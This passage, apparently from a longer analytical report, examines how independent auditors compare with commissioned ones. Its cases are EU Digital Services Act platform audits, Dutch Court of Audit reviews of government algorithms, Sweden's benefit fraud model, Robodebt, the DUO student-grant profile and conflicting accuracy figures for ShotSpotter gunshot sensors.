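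Most of the Commission's findings about Meta and TikTok are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them. In October 2025, it found that both had made it too hard for researchers to get public data (Iyer, 2025, *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*). That month it also raised concerns about how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. Meta's promises to address these concerns became binding in November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

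| Platform | Duty | Paid auditor's opinion | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Honest design, advertising archive, data for researchers | BDO, 2025: none | Found violations, December 2025 |
| X | Assess and reduce systemic risks | FTI, 2024: negative on key parts; BDO, 2025: none | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| Facebook | Handle reports of illegal content and complaints | EY, 2024: none on several parts | Raised concerns, October 2025; made Meta's commitments binding, November 2026 |
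| Facebook and Instagram | Assess and reduce systemic risks | EY, 2024: none | Preliminary finding on scam advertisements, December 2026 |
| Facebook | Data for researchers | EY, 2024: none | Preliminary finding, October 2025 |
| TikTok | Data for researchers | KPMG, 2024: none | Preliminary finding, October 2025 |
| TikTok | Advertising archive | KPMG, 2024: none on the main provision | Accepted binding commitments, 2025 |

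The comparison is almost empty because auditors usually stopped giving opinions once the Commission started investigating. They mostly gave no opinion on the duties where a second one would have been most useful. The table does not show that paid auditors approved conduct that the Commission later condemned.

The preliminary finding on scam advertisements shows what can be missed when an auditor gives no opinion. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements that users saw billions of times. The Commission believes that Meta identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual risk assessments. An auditor comparing successive assessments could have noticed this early. In the first round of audits, EY gave no opinion on the relevant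 duties because the Commission had opened its investigation in April 2024.

In November 2026 the Commission also issued a preliminary finding against TikTok (European Commission, 2026). The Commission wanted changes to the app's main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In the first round of audits, KPMG had given no opinion on TikTok's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

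In its audit of X, FTI had doubts about how the company managed systemic risks, as did the Commission. FTI also concluded that X properly told people what happened to content they had reported, but by August 2025 the Commission was investigating X over that duty too. The Commission's investigations are not findings, so they don't settle whether FTI was right on either point.

Even a full set of audit opinions matched to Commission findings would be hard to interpret. If a paid auditor and the Commission agreed, the auditor might have investigated well or might have copied concerns that the Commission had already made public. FTI began its audit three months after the Commission opened proceedings against X, so it already knew what the Commission suspected. If they disagreed, the auditor might have favoured its client, or the two might have studied different periods or interpreted a vague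 duty differently. Because the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects, its cases cannot show how often auditors wrongly approve a platform that nobody suspects.

A better test would use opinions that auditors gave before the Commission opened an investigation into the same duty. Researchers could then compare how often the Commission found violations after positive opinions and after negative ones. Too few cases have been completed to do this yet.

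Platforms can use the audits in their own defence. X cited its independent audit when it contested the Commission's case on the advertising archive, but the Commission still found a violation and fined X.

### How accounting firms shape the standards

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) predicted much of this before the first reports appeared. It describes how large accounting firms could come to define what a platform audit is.

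They first point out that the Commission's detailed audit rules allow a firm to audit a platform under the Act even if it also audits the platform's accounts. This provision was not in the draft. Big Four firms audit the accounts of nearly all large British and American companies, so a ban on doing both would have shut them out of many contracts.

The platform first proposes the benchmarks for the audit, probably through its own compliance officers, who also organise and supervise it. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is weak can suggest a better one, but under the rules this leads to a "positive with comments" opinion. The platform and the auditor can therefore decide between them what a term such as "timely" means, while researchers and campaigners have little say.

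Using specialists may do little to change this. An accounting firm can hire a smaller company to examine an algorithm, but that company depends on the firm for its next contract, and the firm decides how to use the findings. Terzis and colleagues doubt that a subcontractor's negative view would always reach the final report.

They also see a historical pattern in which accounting firms have often welcomed laws that require audits while resisting laws that tell them how to do the work. Founders of the firms that became Deloitte and PwC helped write an 1868 British law that required railways to use a kind of bookkeeping their firms specialised in.

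The first two rounds support much of this argument. Big Four firms won most of the contracts and used their usual methods. A coalition of accounting firms, rather than the Commission or a court, advised auditors not to judge duties under investigation, and most of the affected auditors followed the advice. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally objected.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why the audits are shallow. Terzis and colleagues also imagined start-ups or non-profits dominating the market, but a start-up can depend on its clients even more than a Big Four firm does. Auditing dozens of duties across a huge platform takes a large staff, which few research groups have. The law is also vague. It gives no measure, for example, of whether a platform has reduced a threat to "civic discourse", so any auditor will be tempted to check the paperwork instead.

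### What the independence rules leave out

The ban on contingent fees stops a platform from paying extra for a good opinion, but the platform still decides who gets the next contract. An auditor can keep a client for ten years, so if it offends the client in the first year, it risks losing nine more years of fees. It could lose even more if it also audits the company's accounts. Terzis and colleagues ask whether PwC or EY, in that position, would hesitate before publishing a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommendation systems.

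The rules mainly remove reasons to favour a client deliberately. Behavioural research suggests that unconscious bias, like that in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, could survive a ban on contingent fees. The ten-year limit also leaves plenty of time for the gradual process that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call moral seduction.

Auditors here can also decline to give an opinion, instead of giving a candid or a shaded one. Declining avoids angering the client and leaves no opinion that could later prove wrong. Heavier penalties for mistaken opinions should encourage honesty in other settings, but here they could make declining more attractive. BDO's report already states that, as far as the law allows, the firm accepts no responsibility to anyone except X.

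Still, nearly all of the first 19 reports contained at least one negative opinion, and by Albert's count only X and AliExpress changed firms. Wikipedia apparently kept its auditor and went from no negative opinions in the first round to the highest share of any service in the second. Paid auditors can evidently be strict, but perhaps mostly about problems that are cheaper to fix, such as late notices and missing documents. X dropped the one auditor that gave negative opinions on systemic risks, although a single case is not enough to establish that the opinions were the reason.

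### What the paid audits achieve

The European audits have revealed information that platforms had kept to themselves. Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook treats 72 hours as "timely" when it handles complaints. He also found that Facebook classes someone as a frequent poster of illegal content after seven violations in a year, and first penalizes them with a 24-hour block in the affected country. Critics can now argue with Facebook about these numbers, which a journalist with a test account would have struggled to discover.

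The law also required X to publish FTI's criticisms and explain in writing why it would not act on them, whereas HireVue made readers sign an agreement before they could see ORCAA's report. X later replaced FTI with BDO, but FTI's report is still public, so anyone can compare the two audits.

The audits also cover far more than the Commission can. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information, opened 15 investigations and concluded three of them. Auditors check every designated service each year, including its compliance with routine duties that may never justify an investigation. Unlike journalists and most academics, they also have a legal right to relevant data.

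Platforms can improve their paperwork, however, without becoming safer. KPMG concluded that systems for assessing risk had "matured" in the second round. Liberties, a campaign group, compared the platforms' risk assessments from the same two rounds and found no meaningful progress in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Both could be right, because KPMG was summarising the work of auditors who mainly checked procedures, while Liberties judged what the assessments contained.

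The next audits should have somewhat firmer standards. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the third round will cover a code of conduct on disinformation for platforms that signed it. Auditors may also use the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting children, under which platforms can no longer rely on just asking users their age. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors who use them will no longer have to start from the platform's own definition of adequate protection.

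## Audits of government algorithms and what was done about them

Government agencies use algorithms to award benefits, choose claims for fraud checks and decide where to send police patrols. Sometimes a public body with its own legal powers examines such a system, and sometimes the agency that runs it, or the ministry above that agency, hires a reviewer. Taxpayers fund both, but an agency that hires its own reviewer can choose the question and ignore the findings, much as a company can. Unlike a company, an agency usually has a minister who must answer for it in parliament, which affects whether it acts on the findings.

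### What makes a state audit office independent

A state audit office checks how a government spends money and runs its services. In its 2007 Mexico Declaration, INTOSAI, the international association of these offices, said that to be independent, an office needs legal protection for its mandate and leaders, enough money of its own, unrestricted access to records, and the right to decide what to report and when.

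The Dutch constitution provides for a Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The government appoints its board members from candidates nominated by the House of Representatives, and they serve until retirement. The Court audits every ministry's annual report (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*), so a ministry that dislikes the result cannot switch to a more lenient auditor.

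Ministers do not choose which algorithms the Court examines, either. When a member of parliament asked in early 2025 what the Court would examine that year, the state secretary for digitisation had to ask the Court. He could report only that it would examine three algorithms, as in previous years, and that its board could add more (Ministerie van BZK's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2025). The organisations concerned already knew they were on the list, so they had time to prepare, unlike the plants in Gujarat before a backcheck.

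In the earlier model of the auditor's choice, these arrangements make the chance of losing the client close to zero. An audit office may still have reasons to be gentle. It needs officials to cooperate, and because it looks more effective when ministers accept its recommendations, it may be tempted to recommend what they will accept.

The bigger weakness is that an audit office usually cannot make an agency change anything. It reports to parliament and relies on members of parliament, ministers or newspapers to take up the findings. Many audit offices also have few staff who can analyse a statistical model, so they tend to examine policies and controls rather than the model's results.

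### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit began auditing algorithms during the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its first audit of them, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), concluded that the government designed algorithms around its own interests rather than those of citizens. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in consultation with many government organisations.

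In May 2022 the Court applied that list to nine algorithms and published the results in English as *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), explains how the Court chose them. The Court started with its own 2021 inventory and added suggestions from a research institute, the national ombudsman, news stories and its own audit teams. It then favoured those that had a large effect on people or businesses and seemed most likely to be misused, while making sure to include several policy areas and both simple and complex techniques. The Court warned that, because it chose the algorithms by risk, the results support no general conclusions about the government.

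The Court also limited the audit to algorithms in use. That excluded the best-known Dutch example of a harmful algorithm, the benefits service's old risk model, which the service had stopped using in July 2020. The model had used nationality to help decide whose applications officials should check by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority had judged this use of nationality discriminatory.

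The framework covers management and accountability, data and model, privacy, and IT controls, and its ethical principles apply to all four. The published results score each algorithm on 12 main elements, such as whether anyone had checked for bias, whether the agency had assessed the privacy risks, and who could change the code. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any element.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
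|---|---|---|
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts, including no bias check |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several counts, including poor control over an outside supplier |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including poor control over an outside supplier |
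| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores businesses' applications for Covid support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits service | Helps assess applications for rent allowance | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
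| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Passed |

The six algorithms out of nine that failed had very different problems. The Social Insurance Bank could not show that only the right staff had access to its pension algorithm. The police had not checked whether their predictions were biased, had not assessed the privacy risks, and had collected nationality data they did not need, although they did not use it in the calculations. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and both complex ones failed.

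The audit tested whether agencies had controls, not whether the algorithms treated people fairly. The Court wrote that it could not rule out bias in some systems because most of the organisations had not looked for it. The reporters who obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model could change a person's sex in the data and see whether the score changed. The Court reports no such test, although the agencies had let it inspect the models they used.

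The Court could not fully examine one model, a photo checker that the National Office for Identity Data had bought from an outside supplier. The office had not agreed clearly with the supplier on what the software should do or how to verify it, and neither the office nor the Court knew which features of a photograph it used. If the software rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others, the office had no way to notice. The Court had the power to inspect the office, but the office had given up the information the Court needed when it bought the software.

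### Six agencies mark their own work

Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitisation, replied a week before publication, in the Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022). She thanked the Court, called its judgement firm and promised to work on the shortcomings. Because this would take time, she had asked the ministries to have their own information and privacy officers check whether the agencies could responsibly keep using the six algorithms in the meantime, and every agency concluded that it could.

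This handed the result of a public audit over to first-party reviews. The officers worked for the organisations whose systems had failed, or for their ministries, and had little time. Their reasons varied considerably in quality.

- The identity data office accepted the findings. It had already written the missing privacy assessment and set new requirements for its supplier. It argued that switching the software off could leave travellers with photographs that caused trouble at borders.
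- The Enterprise Agency had fixed the privacy problem and taken further measures on the other three findings. Stopping, it argued, would leave businesses waiting for Covid support.
- The benefits service relied on general IT controls that covered the whole system in which the algorithm ran. The Court had specifically criticised agencies for relying on general controls.
- The Social Insurance Bank objected that the framework was mainly meant for self-learning algorithms, whereas its own followed fixed rules. The Court had deliberately included simple algorithms, because they can affect people just as much.
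- The migration directorate called the risks acceptable and expected its IT supplier to meet the government's security standard by the end of 2022.
- The police rejected the Court's criterion altogether.

The Court noticed that the agencies' responses differed in tone from the state secretary's. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), it called the responses of the police and the migration directorate "particularly worrying" and urged the responsible minister to make both organisations deal with the risks, but it could not compel the minister to do so.

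Some of the agencies had a reasonable concern about disruption, and the Court warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the benefits service dropped its old risk model, it needed more people to check applications and could no longer direct its existing staff to the riskiest ones. Disruption is a reason to fix an algorithm quickly, but it has no bearing on whether the algorithm is fair.

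### The police and the Crime Anticipation System

The police system, CAS, had been in use since October 2015. According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the government's Algorithm Register, it divided an area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it used 12 weeks of data to count recent incidents of one type of crime and known suspects of that crime who lived nearby. A statistical model then estimated the chance of another such incident, and the local team got a map of the highest-risk squares.

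The police had two main objections. They thought the Court had overstated the risk of CAS, which predicted crime in places and made no decisions about individuals. They also said the Court had applied the wrong law, because a separate Dutch act, not the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs police data.

The legal objection has some force on privacy. In *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, the justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), told parliament that the two laws exclude each other and that the police act gives officers more room to use sensitive data. She said nobody could predict what the Court would have concluded under the right law. But the objection does not explain why the police had no bias check, and the Court had also based its IT requirements on an international security standard and the government's own rules.

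The argument about places is weaker than it sounds, because people meet the police more often when a map leads a team to patrol their neighbourhood more heavily. The minister answered that CAS relied mainly on crimes reported by the public, so what officers saw on extra patrols would not feed back into the predictions. She accepted that those reports could be biased. The count of known suspects raises a similar problem, because it depends partly on whom the police have identified in the past. Without a bias check, nobody could tell how much either problem mattered.

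The Court's findings reached the minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, through parliament. Within a week of publication, two members asked her about a story in the newspaper Trouw on possible bias in police algorithms (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022, *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*), and they asked more questions in September. In her November answers, she still defended CAS and denied that the law required a privacy assessment, but said the police had begun work on an impact assessment anyway. The police had also stopped accepting a statistic on the share of "non-Western" immigrants in each neighbourhood, which they had received in a dataset from the national statistics office but never used in CAS.

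CAS stayed in use for another three years. When the minister answered, 160 local teams were using it for burglary and 71 for nuisance caused by young people. The police phased it out from 1 December 2025. The public learned of this mainly from a story in the newspaper NRC the following February, which said the police had dropped it quietly.

Members of parliament then asked why. The new justice minister, Van Weel (2026), in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, credited a quality review that the police had started about a year and a half earlier. He said that CAS no longer met current standards, that its exact value to police work was unclear, and that the police had decided fixing it would cost more than it was worth. He did not mention the Court of Audit, but said the police had changed the algorithm several times over the years, partly because of concerns raised by groups such as Amnesty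 International.

The audit may have contributed to the police's decision to abandon CAS. It led to questions in parliament, and the police replied by announcing an impact assessment. The register shows that they completed one. But the police could have abandoned CAS for the reasons Van Weel gave even without the Court's audit, and new European rules on AI had given them another reason to review old systems. The audit deserves more credit for the smaller changes of 2022, some of which the police made while they were still talking to the auditors.

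### The same recommendations, year after year

How often the Court has had to repeat itself is a better guide to its influence. Two of its four recommendations in 2022, on supplier agreements and IT controls, were already in the 2021 report. In September 2024 the Court wrote to parliament about the migration directorate's search algorithm, in *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Ministerie van Asiel en Migratie (XX)* (2024). It rated the remaining risk "high" and had begun a new audit of the algorithm. The Court also reported that it had again found weak IT controls in a newer algorithm, which processes airline passengers' data for border checks, and that ministries had not agreed on who was responsible for the data.

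IT controls across the government took even longer. Since its audit of 2018, the Court has pressed the interior minister to set minimum requirements and check that ministries meet them. In answers to parliament in June 2025 (Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2025), it reported that the requirements had been introduced only that year and that nobody was yet supervising compliance across the government.

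The Court had more success with its audit framework. After the 2022 audit, the government planned a common framework for using algorithms, based partly on the Court's, according to answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publication service. An agency that objected to the Court's framework in 2022 might therefore find much of it in government policy. Audit offices may have more influence by shaping policy than through any single verdict, although this influence is slow and hard to measure.

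For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register. The Court concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Because the audit relied on self-reporting, it could have missed systems that organisations did not recognise as AI or preferred not to mention.

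In 2025 the Court audited three models that select people or businesses for checks or help. One picks out benefit recipients for personal guidance, one looks for a type of VAT fraud, and one flags unemployed people who may have lost their jobs through their own fault. When members of parliament asked whether the public could find these models in the register, the Court answered that the unemployment model was listed but the benefits model was not. The tax authority's model was missing at the time of the audit but had since been added. This is a modest result, but outsiders need to know a model exists before they can ask questions about it.

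In February 2026, government inspectors reported errors in an algorithm that the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The most serious was that the system underestimated the risk, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). An official told the television programme Nieuwsuur that she could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the system, but thought it very unlikely. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that the same algorithm's use of postcodes could lead to indirect ethnic profiling, and the ministry had decided that the science supported using neighbourhood and income. An agency could have fully addressed that warning and still missed the errors the inspectors found, because the researchers and the inspectors had asked different questions.

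### Sweden's inspectorate and the benefit agency

Some public bodies that audit government algorithms are less well protected than the Dutch Court. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate, ISF, reviews the agency that pays sickness and parental benefits. Its director-general, Ighe (2022), described its position in *Det här är Inspektionen för socialförsäkringen*. ISF belongs to the Ministry of Health and Social Affairs and had 51 employees. It takes assignments from the government but can also start its own reviews. It cannot punish an agency or issue binding rules. The government can also decide where ISF works, and in January 2018 ordered it to move from Stockholm to Gothenburg.

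That year the inspectorate ISF published a review of a statistical model that the benefit agency used to detect fraud. The model selected which parents to investigate among those who claimed money for staying at home with a sick child. ISF concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency disputed the analysis and continued to use machine learning to select claims.

The finding attracted little attention for six years. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the Rotterdam investigation, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their own analysis. They found that the system disproportionately flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds, low incomes or no university education. Among people who had done nothing wrong, members of these groups were more likely to be investigated. The agency replied that its system complied with Swedish law. Amnesty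 International called on the agency to stop using the system.

The reporters' conclusion was close to the inspectorate's, so the 2018 audit seems to have been candid and broadly right. Its weakness was that the agency could reject the finding and continue as before. Dutch agencies could do the same, but the Court's report went straight to parliament, where members used it to question a minister within days.

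### Robodebt and a report that never arrived

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when the agency that runs a system also commissions the review. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not supply payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and used the result to calculate a debt.

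Averaging annual income failed because benefits depended on income in each two-week period. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight they were on benefits.

By early 2017 the Robodebt scheme was drawing angry press coverage, and the department responsible hired the consultancy PwC to review it. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, PwC never delivered a final report. The department could tell critics that it had called in outside experts, but there was no finished report for parliament to read or for anyone to request or leak.

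The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also examined the scheme in 2017, but it continued. The Ombudsman recommended improvements to how the department dealt with people but did not settle whether averaging income was lawful. The department in charge of benefits policy had received internal legal advice in 2014 that it was not. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. A right to documents is therefore less useful when the auditor depends on officials to reveal which documents matter.

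A court case finally forced the government to act. In November 2019, just after announcing that it would no longer rely on averaging alone, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for a debt raised against Deanna Amato, a former student. It then issued refunds and settled a class action. The Royal Commission came last, when the scheme had been over for three years. It could compel witnesses to testify, so it was able to explain in detail what the earlier reviews had missed.

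### DUO and the student grants

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, provides the strongest evidence that an agency's own reviewers do not always protect it. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. To catch those who only pretended to have moved out, DUO used a risk profile to choose whom to check. The profile took account of a student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' home.

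In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that students with a migration background were heavily overrepresented among those DUO had accused of cheating. The education minister suspended use of the profile that month, pending an investigation. Separate reviews by PwC and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, found that DUO's checks had fallen disproportionately on students with a migration background. In March 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and later that year the government decided to compensate the students affected.

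PwC took part in both the Australian and the Dutch cases, with opposite results. The firm's independence probably does not explain the difference, since each government chose and paid it. The Dutch minister had already stopped the system and told parliament that he wanted to know what had gone wrong. Journalists had published a specific accusation, which gave PwC a definite question to answer, and a second reviewer was examining the same checks. A vague or missing report would have embarrassed the minister more than a critical one. In Australia, the government was still running and defending the scheme.

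This fits the earlier model fairly well. When the client has already committed to hearing bad news and reporters are waiting to check the findings, a reviewer risks much more by whitewashing than by being candid. Two cases cannot establish that this is the reason, especially since the countries and schemes differed in many other ways.

### What came before action

| System | First outside finding | Response | What came just before the main action |
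|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch passport photo checker | Court of Audit, 2022 | Office accepted the findings | The audit itself |
| Dutch police crime predictions | Court of Audit, 2022, among others | Police rejected the criterion and made small changes | The police's own review; withdrawn from December 2025 |
| Swedish benefit checks | Inspectorate, 2018 | Agency rejected the finding | No withdrawal before the press investigation of November 2024 |
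| Robodebt | Ombudsman, 2017 | Government kept the scheme | A court case, 2019 |
| DUO student grants | Journalists, 2023 | Minister stopped the profile within the month | Press reports, followed by two commissioned reviews |

Audits led most directly to small changes, such as completing a missing privacy assessment or tightening a supplier's terms. No agency in the table ended a system or repaid anyone because of a public audit alone. The biggest changes at DUO and in Australia followed outside pressure. The response was faster at DUO, where the minister acted within weeks.

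Audits can influence what governments do. Rotterdam paused its welfare-fraud model in 2021 after criticism from government-backed auditors, two years before reporters published their analysis of it. New York City's enforcement department accepted most of the State Comptroller's recommendations on the city's hiring law, though that doesn't mean it has carried them out.

These cases are not a random sample, and those that reached the press or the courts are overrepresented. A scandal leaves court records, a parliamentary inquiry and hundreds of news stories, while a system that an agency quietly corrects after a critical audit may leave only a line in an annual report. Reviews that an agency commissioned and then buried are also missing, except for the few, like PwC's, that a later inquiry uncovered. The Netherlands appears so often partly because its Court of Audit publishes its audits and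 its ministers answer written questions in public, so outsiders can follow a finding for years. The table cannot show how often audits work, or whether public audits work more often than commissioned reviews.

The order of events is also a poor guide to their causes. Press coverage of DUO brought the issue to the minister's attention, and the reviews probably would not have happened without it. But he did not apologize until the reviews gave him findings he could act on. Without them, DUO could have continued to dispute whether there was a problem at all.

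A sounder comparison would check every recommendation an audit office made on algorithms after a fixed time, say two years, using evidence other than the agency's own account. It would do the same for every review that agencies commissioned, including unpublished ones. The Court of Audit promised in 2022 to follow the progress of all its recommendations, so the audit office's half of the material may already exist. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. If they counted only withdrawn algorithms, they would record the passport photo office as a failure, although it fixed some of the problems the auditors found and kept software that may well work better than tired officials checking photographs by eye.

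## The same system audited for different commissioners

The audits of Dutch, Swedish and Australian government algorithms covered different systems, so their results may have differed because some systems were worse than others. Comparing several audits of one system largely removes that problem. Auditors working for different commissioners have reached very different conclusions about police gunshot sensors, a score for predicting reoffending, and London's facial recognition cameras.

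Such disagreements have three main explanations. The auditors may have asked different questions, so their answers need not conflict. One may have had access to people, records or test conditions that the other lacked. Or one may have slanted the results to suit a commissioner or a cause. Slanting is the hardest to prove, partly because a commissioner who can choose a favourable question, as HireVue largely could, has little need for it.

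### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter sells police a network of microphones that pick up loud bangs. Software works out where each sound came from and filters out any that clearly weren't gunshots. An employee then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, says the system is 97% accurate.

ShotSpotter hired a consultancy to check that claim. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) put accuracy at 97.69% for 2019 to 2021, and Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put it at 97.63% for 2022. The false alert rate was 0.36% in both periods. The consultants used ShotSpotter's records of the alerts it had sent and the errors its police clients had reported. ShotSpotter decided whether each reported error was real, so an alert counted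 as correct unless the police reported an error and the company agreed.

The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, used records from Chicago's emergency dispatch office to examine what officers found when they responded to ShotSpotter alerts. It filed the results in court to support a defendant challenging the system's reliability. According to *Research Findings*, a page on the group's campaign website, End Police Surveillance, 89% of deployments between July 2019 and April 2021 turned up no evidence of gun crime. The group dismisses the 97% figure on the same page as "just a tally of customer complaints".

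Chicago's Inspector General, who can investigate city departments under city law, then examined records from the same dispatch office. The resulting report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), counted 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Of these, 4,556 led to a case report for a likely gun crime, which is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The Inspector General included alerts that the dispatch office had tagged as duplicates, which probably lowers the percentage, because two alerts about one shooting may produce only one case report.

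New York City's Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, examined how the police managed their ShotSpotter contract. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* reports that the monthly share of alerts that were confirmed as shootings ranged from 8% to 20% across eight sampled months.

| Commissioner | Question | Data | Headline figure | Conclusion |
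|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter, which hired Edgeworth Analytics | How many errors did clients report and the company accept? | The company's own records from all clients | 97.69% accurate, 2019–2021 | The company's claim is valid |
| MacArthur Justice Center | How often did police find evidence of a gun crime? | Chicago dispatch records | 89% of deployments found none | Most deployments are "unfounded" |
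| Chicago Office of Inspector General | How often did police find evidence of a gun crime, and whom did they stop? | Chicago dispatch records and reports of police stops | 9.1% of alerts led to evidence | Alerts rarely produce documented evidence |
| New York City Comptroller | Do the police monitor the contract properly? | Contract, invoices and police records of alerts | 8–20% of alerts confirmed, depending on the month | The city should not renew without a fuller evaluation |

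### One month, several accuracy rates

New York's figures for June 2023 show how much the definition of accuracy matters. Police responded to 940 alerts that month. They confirmed 122 as shootings and classified 47 as unfounded, meaning the noise was something else, such as firecrackers. They could not confirm the other 771.

| How the auditor counts | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An alert is correct unless police find it was wrong | (940 − 47) ÷ 940 | 95% |
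| Unconfirmed alerts are left out | 122 ÷ (122 + 47) | 72% |
| An alert is correct only if police confirm it | 122 ÷ 940 | 13% |

Edgeworth's method is more generous to ShotSpotter than any of these, because it counts an error only if the police also report it to the company. New York police classified 5% of that month's alerts as unfounded, about 14 times the false-alert rate that Edgeworth reported across all clients in 2022. One month in one city is weak evidence of the national rate, but the size of the gap suggests that many false alerts never enter the company's count of errors.

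Edgeworth Analytics tested whether clients that seldom report errors had inflated the result. When it removed the 10% of clients that reported least often, accuracy for 2021 fell only from 97.79% to 97.26%. This test works only if the remaining clients report most of their false alerts. If nearly all police forces ignore alerts that turn up nothing, as the MacArthur Justice Center says Chicago's does, removing that 10% would change very little.

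New York's contract uses yet another measure, the number of alerts sent divided by the total of alerts sent and shootings missed, with a target of 90%. False alerts therefore raise the score. In January 2022 ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts in Manhattan and missed or wrongly dismissed 20 shootings, which gave it a score of 84%. If it had also sent 100 alerts about backfiring cars, it would have scored 202 ÷ 222, or 91%, and met the target.

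The low figures from Chicago and New York have the opposite weakness, because a real shooting may leave nothing for officers to find. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, a critique paid for by ShotSpotter, applied the study's method to emergency calls reporting that someone had been shot. Only 49% of those calls ended with a gun-crime code. For example, a victim might have left for hospital before the police arrived, and the dispatch office does not update its codes after later investigations.

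This is a strong objection to treating every unconfirmed alert as false. But it cannot show how many were real gunfire, and Edgeworth Analytics acknowledges that calls about a person shot are not comparable with ShotSpotter alerts in general. New York police make a similar objection to the Comptroller's figures, but they do not track whether later evidence confirms an alert.

The auditors disagreed mostly because they asked different questions. In Chicago, campaigners at the MacArthur Justice Center and the Inspector General had different reasons for doing their studies, but they used the same kind of records and got almost the same answer. In the Inspector General's data, 89.1% of alerts with a recorded outcome led to no gun-crime report, compared with 89% in the MacArthur Justice Center's study.

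None of these auditors had a set of sounds whose true source they knew, and they needed that more than access. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) criticise ShotSpotter for not documenting tests of its system in realistic conditions, and argue that its accuracy figures lack scientific rigour. An auditor could run such a test by firing guns and setting off firecrackers at recorded times and places.

The US National Institute of Justice funded research on a different question, whether ShotSpotter reduces crime. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, written by one of the researchers, describes a study of more than 15 years of data from Chicago and Kansas City. The Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024) reports that the system did not reduce gun crime where police used it, or lead to more arrests and convictions. This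 result does not contradict Edgeworth's either, because ShotSpotter could detect gunfire accurately and still have no effect on crime.

Police may also value the system for reasons these crime figures don't measure. In June 2023, nobody called 911 about 33 of New York's 122 confirmed shootings. Officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute and 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, although public data had suggested a difference of five minutes. The police rejected the Comptroller's advice on renewal, and SoundThinking (2025) announced a new multi-year contract worth about $21.8 million.

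### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

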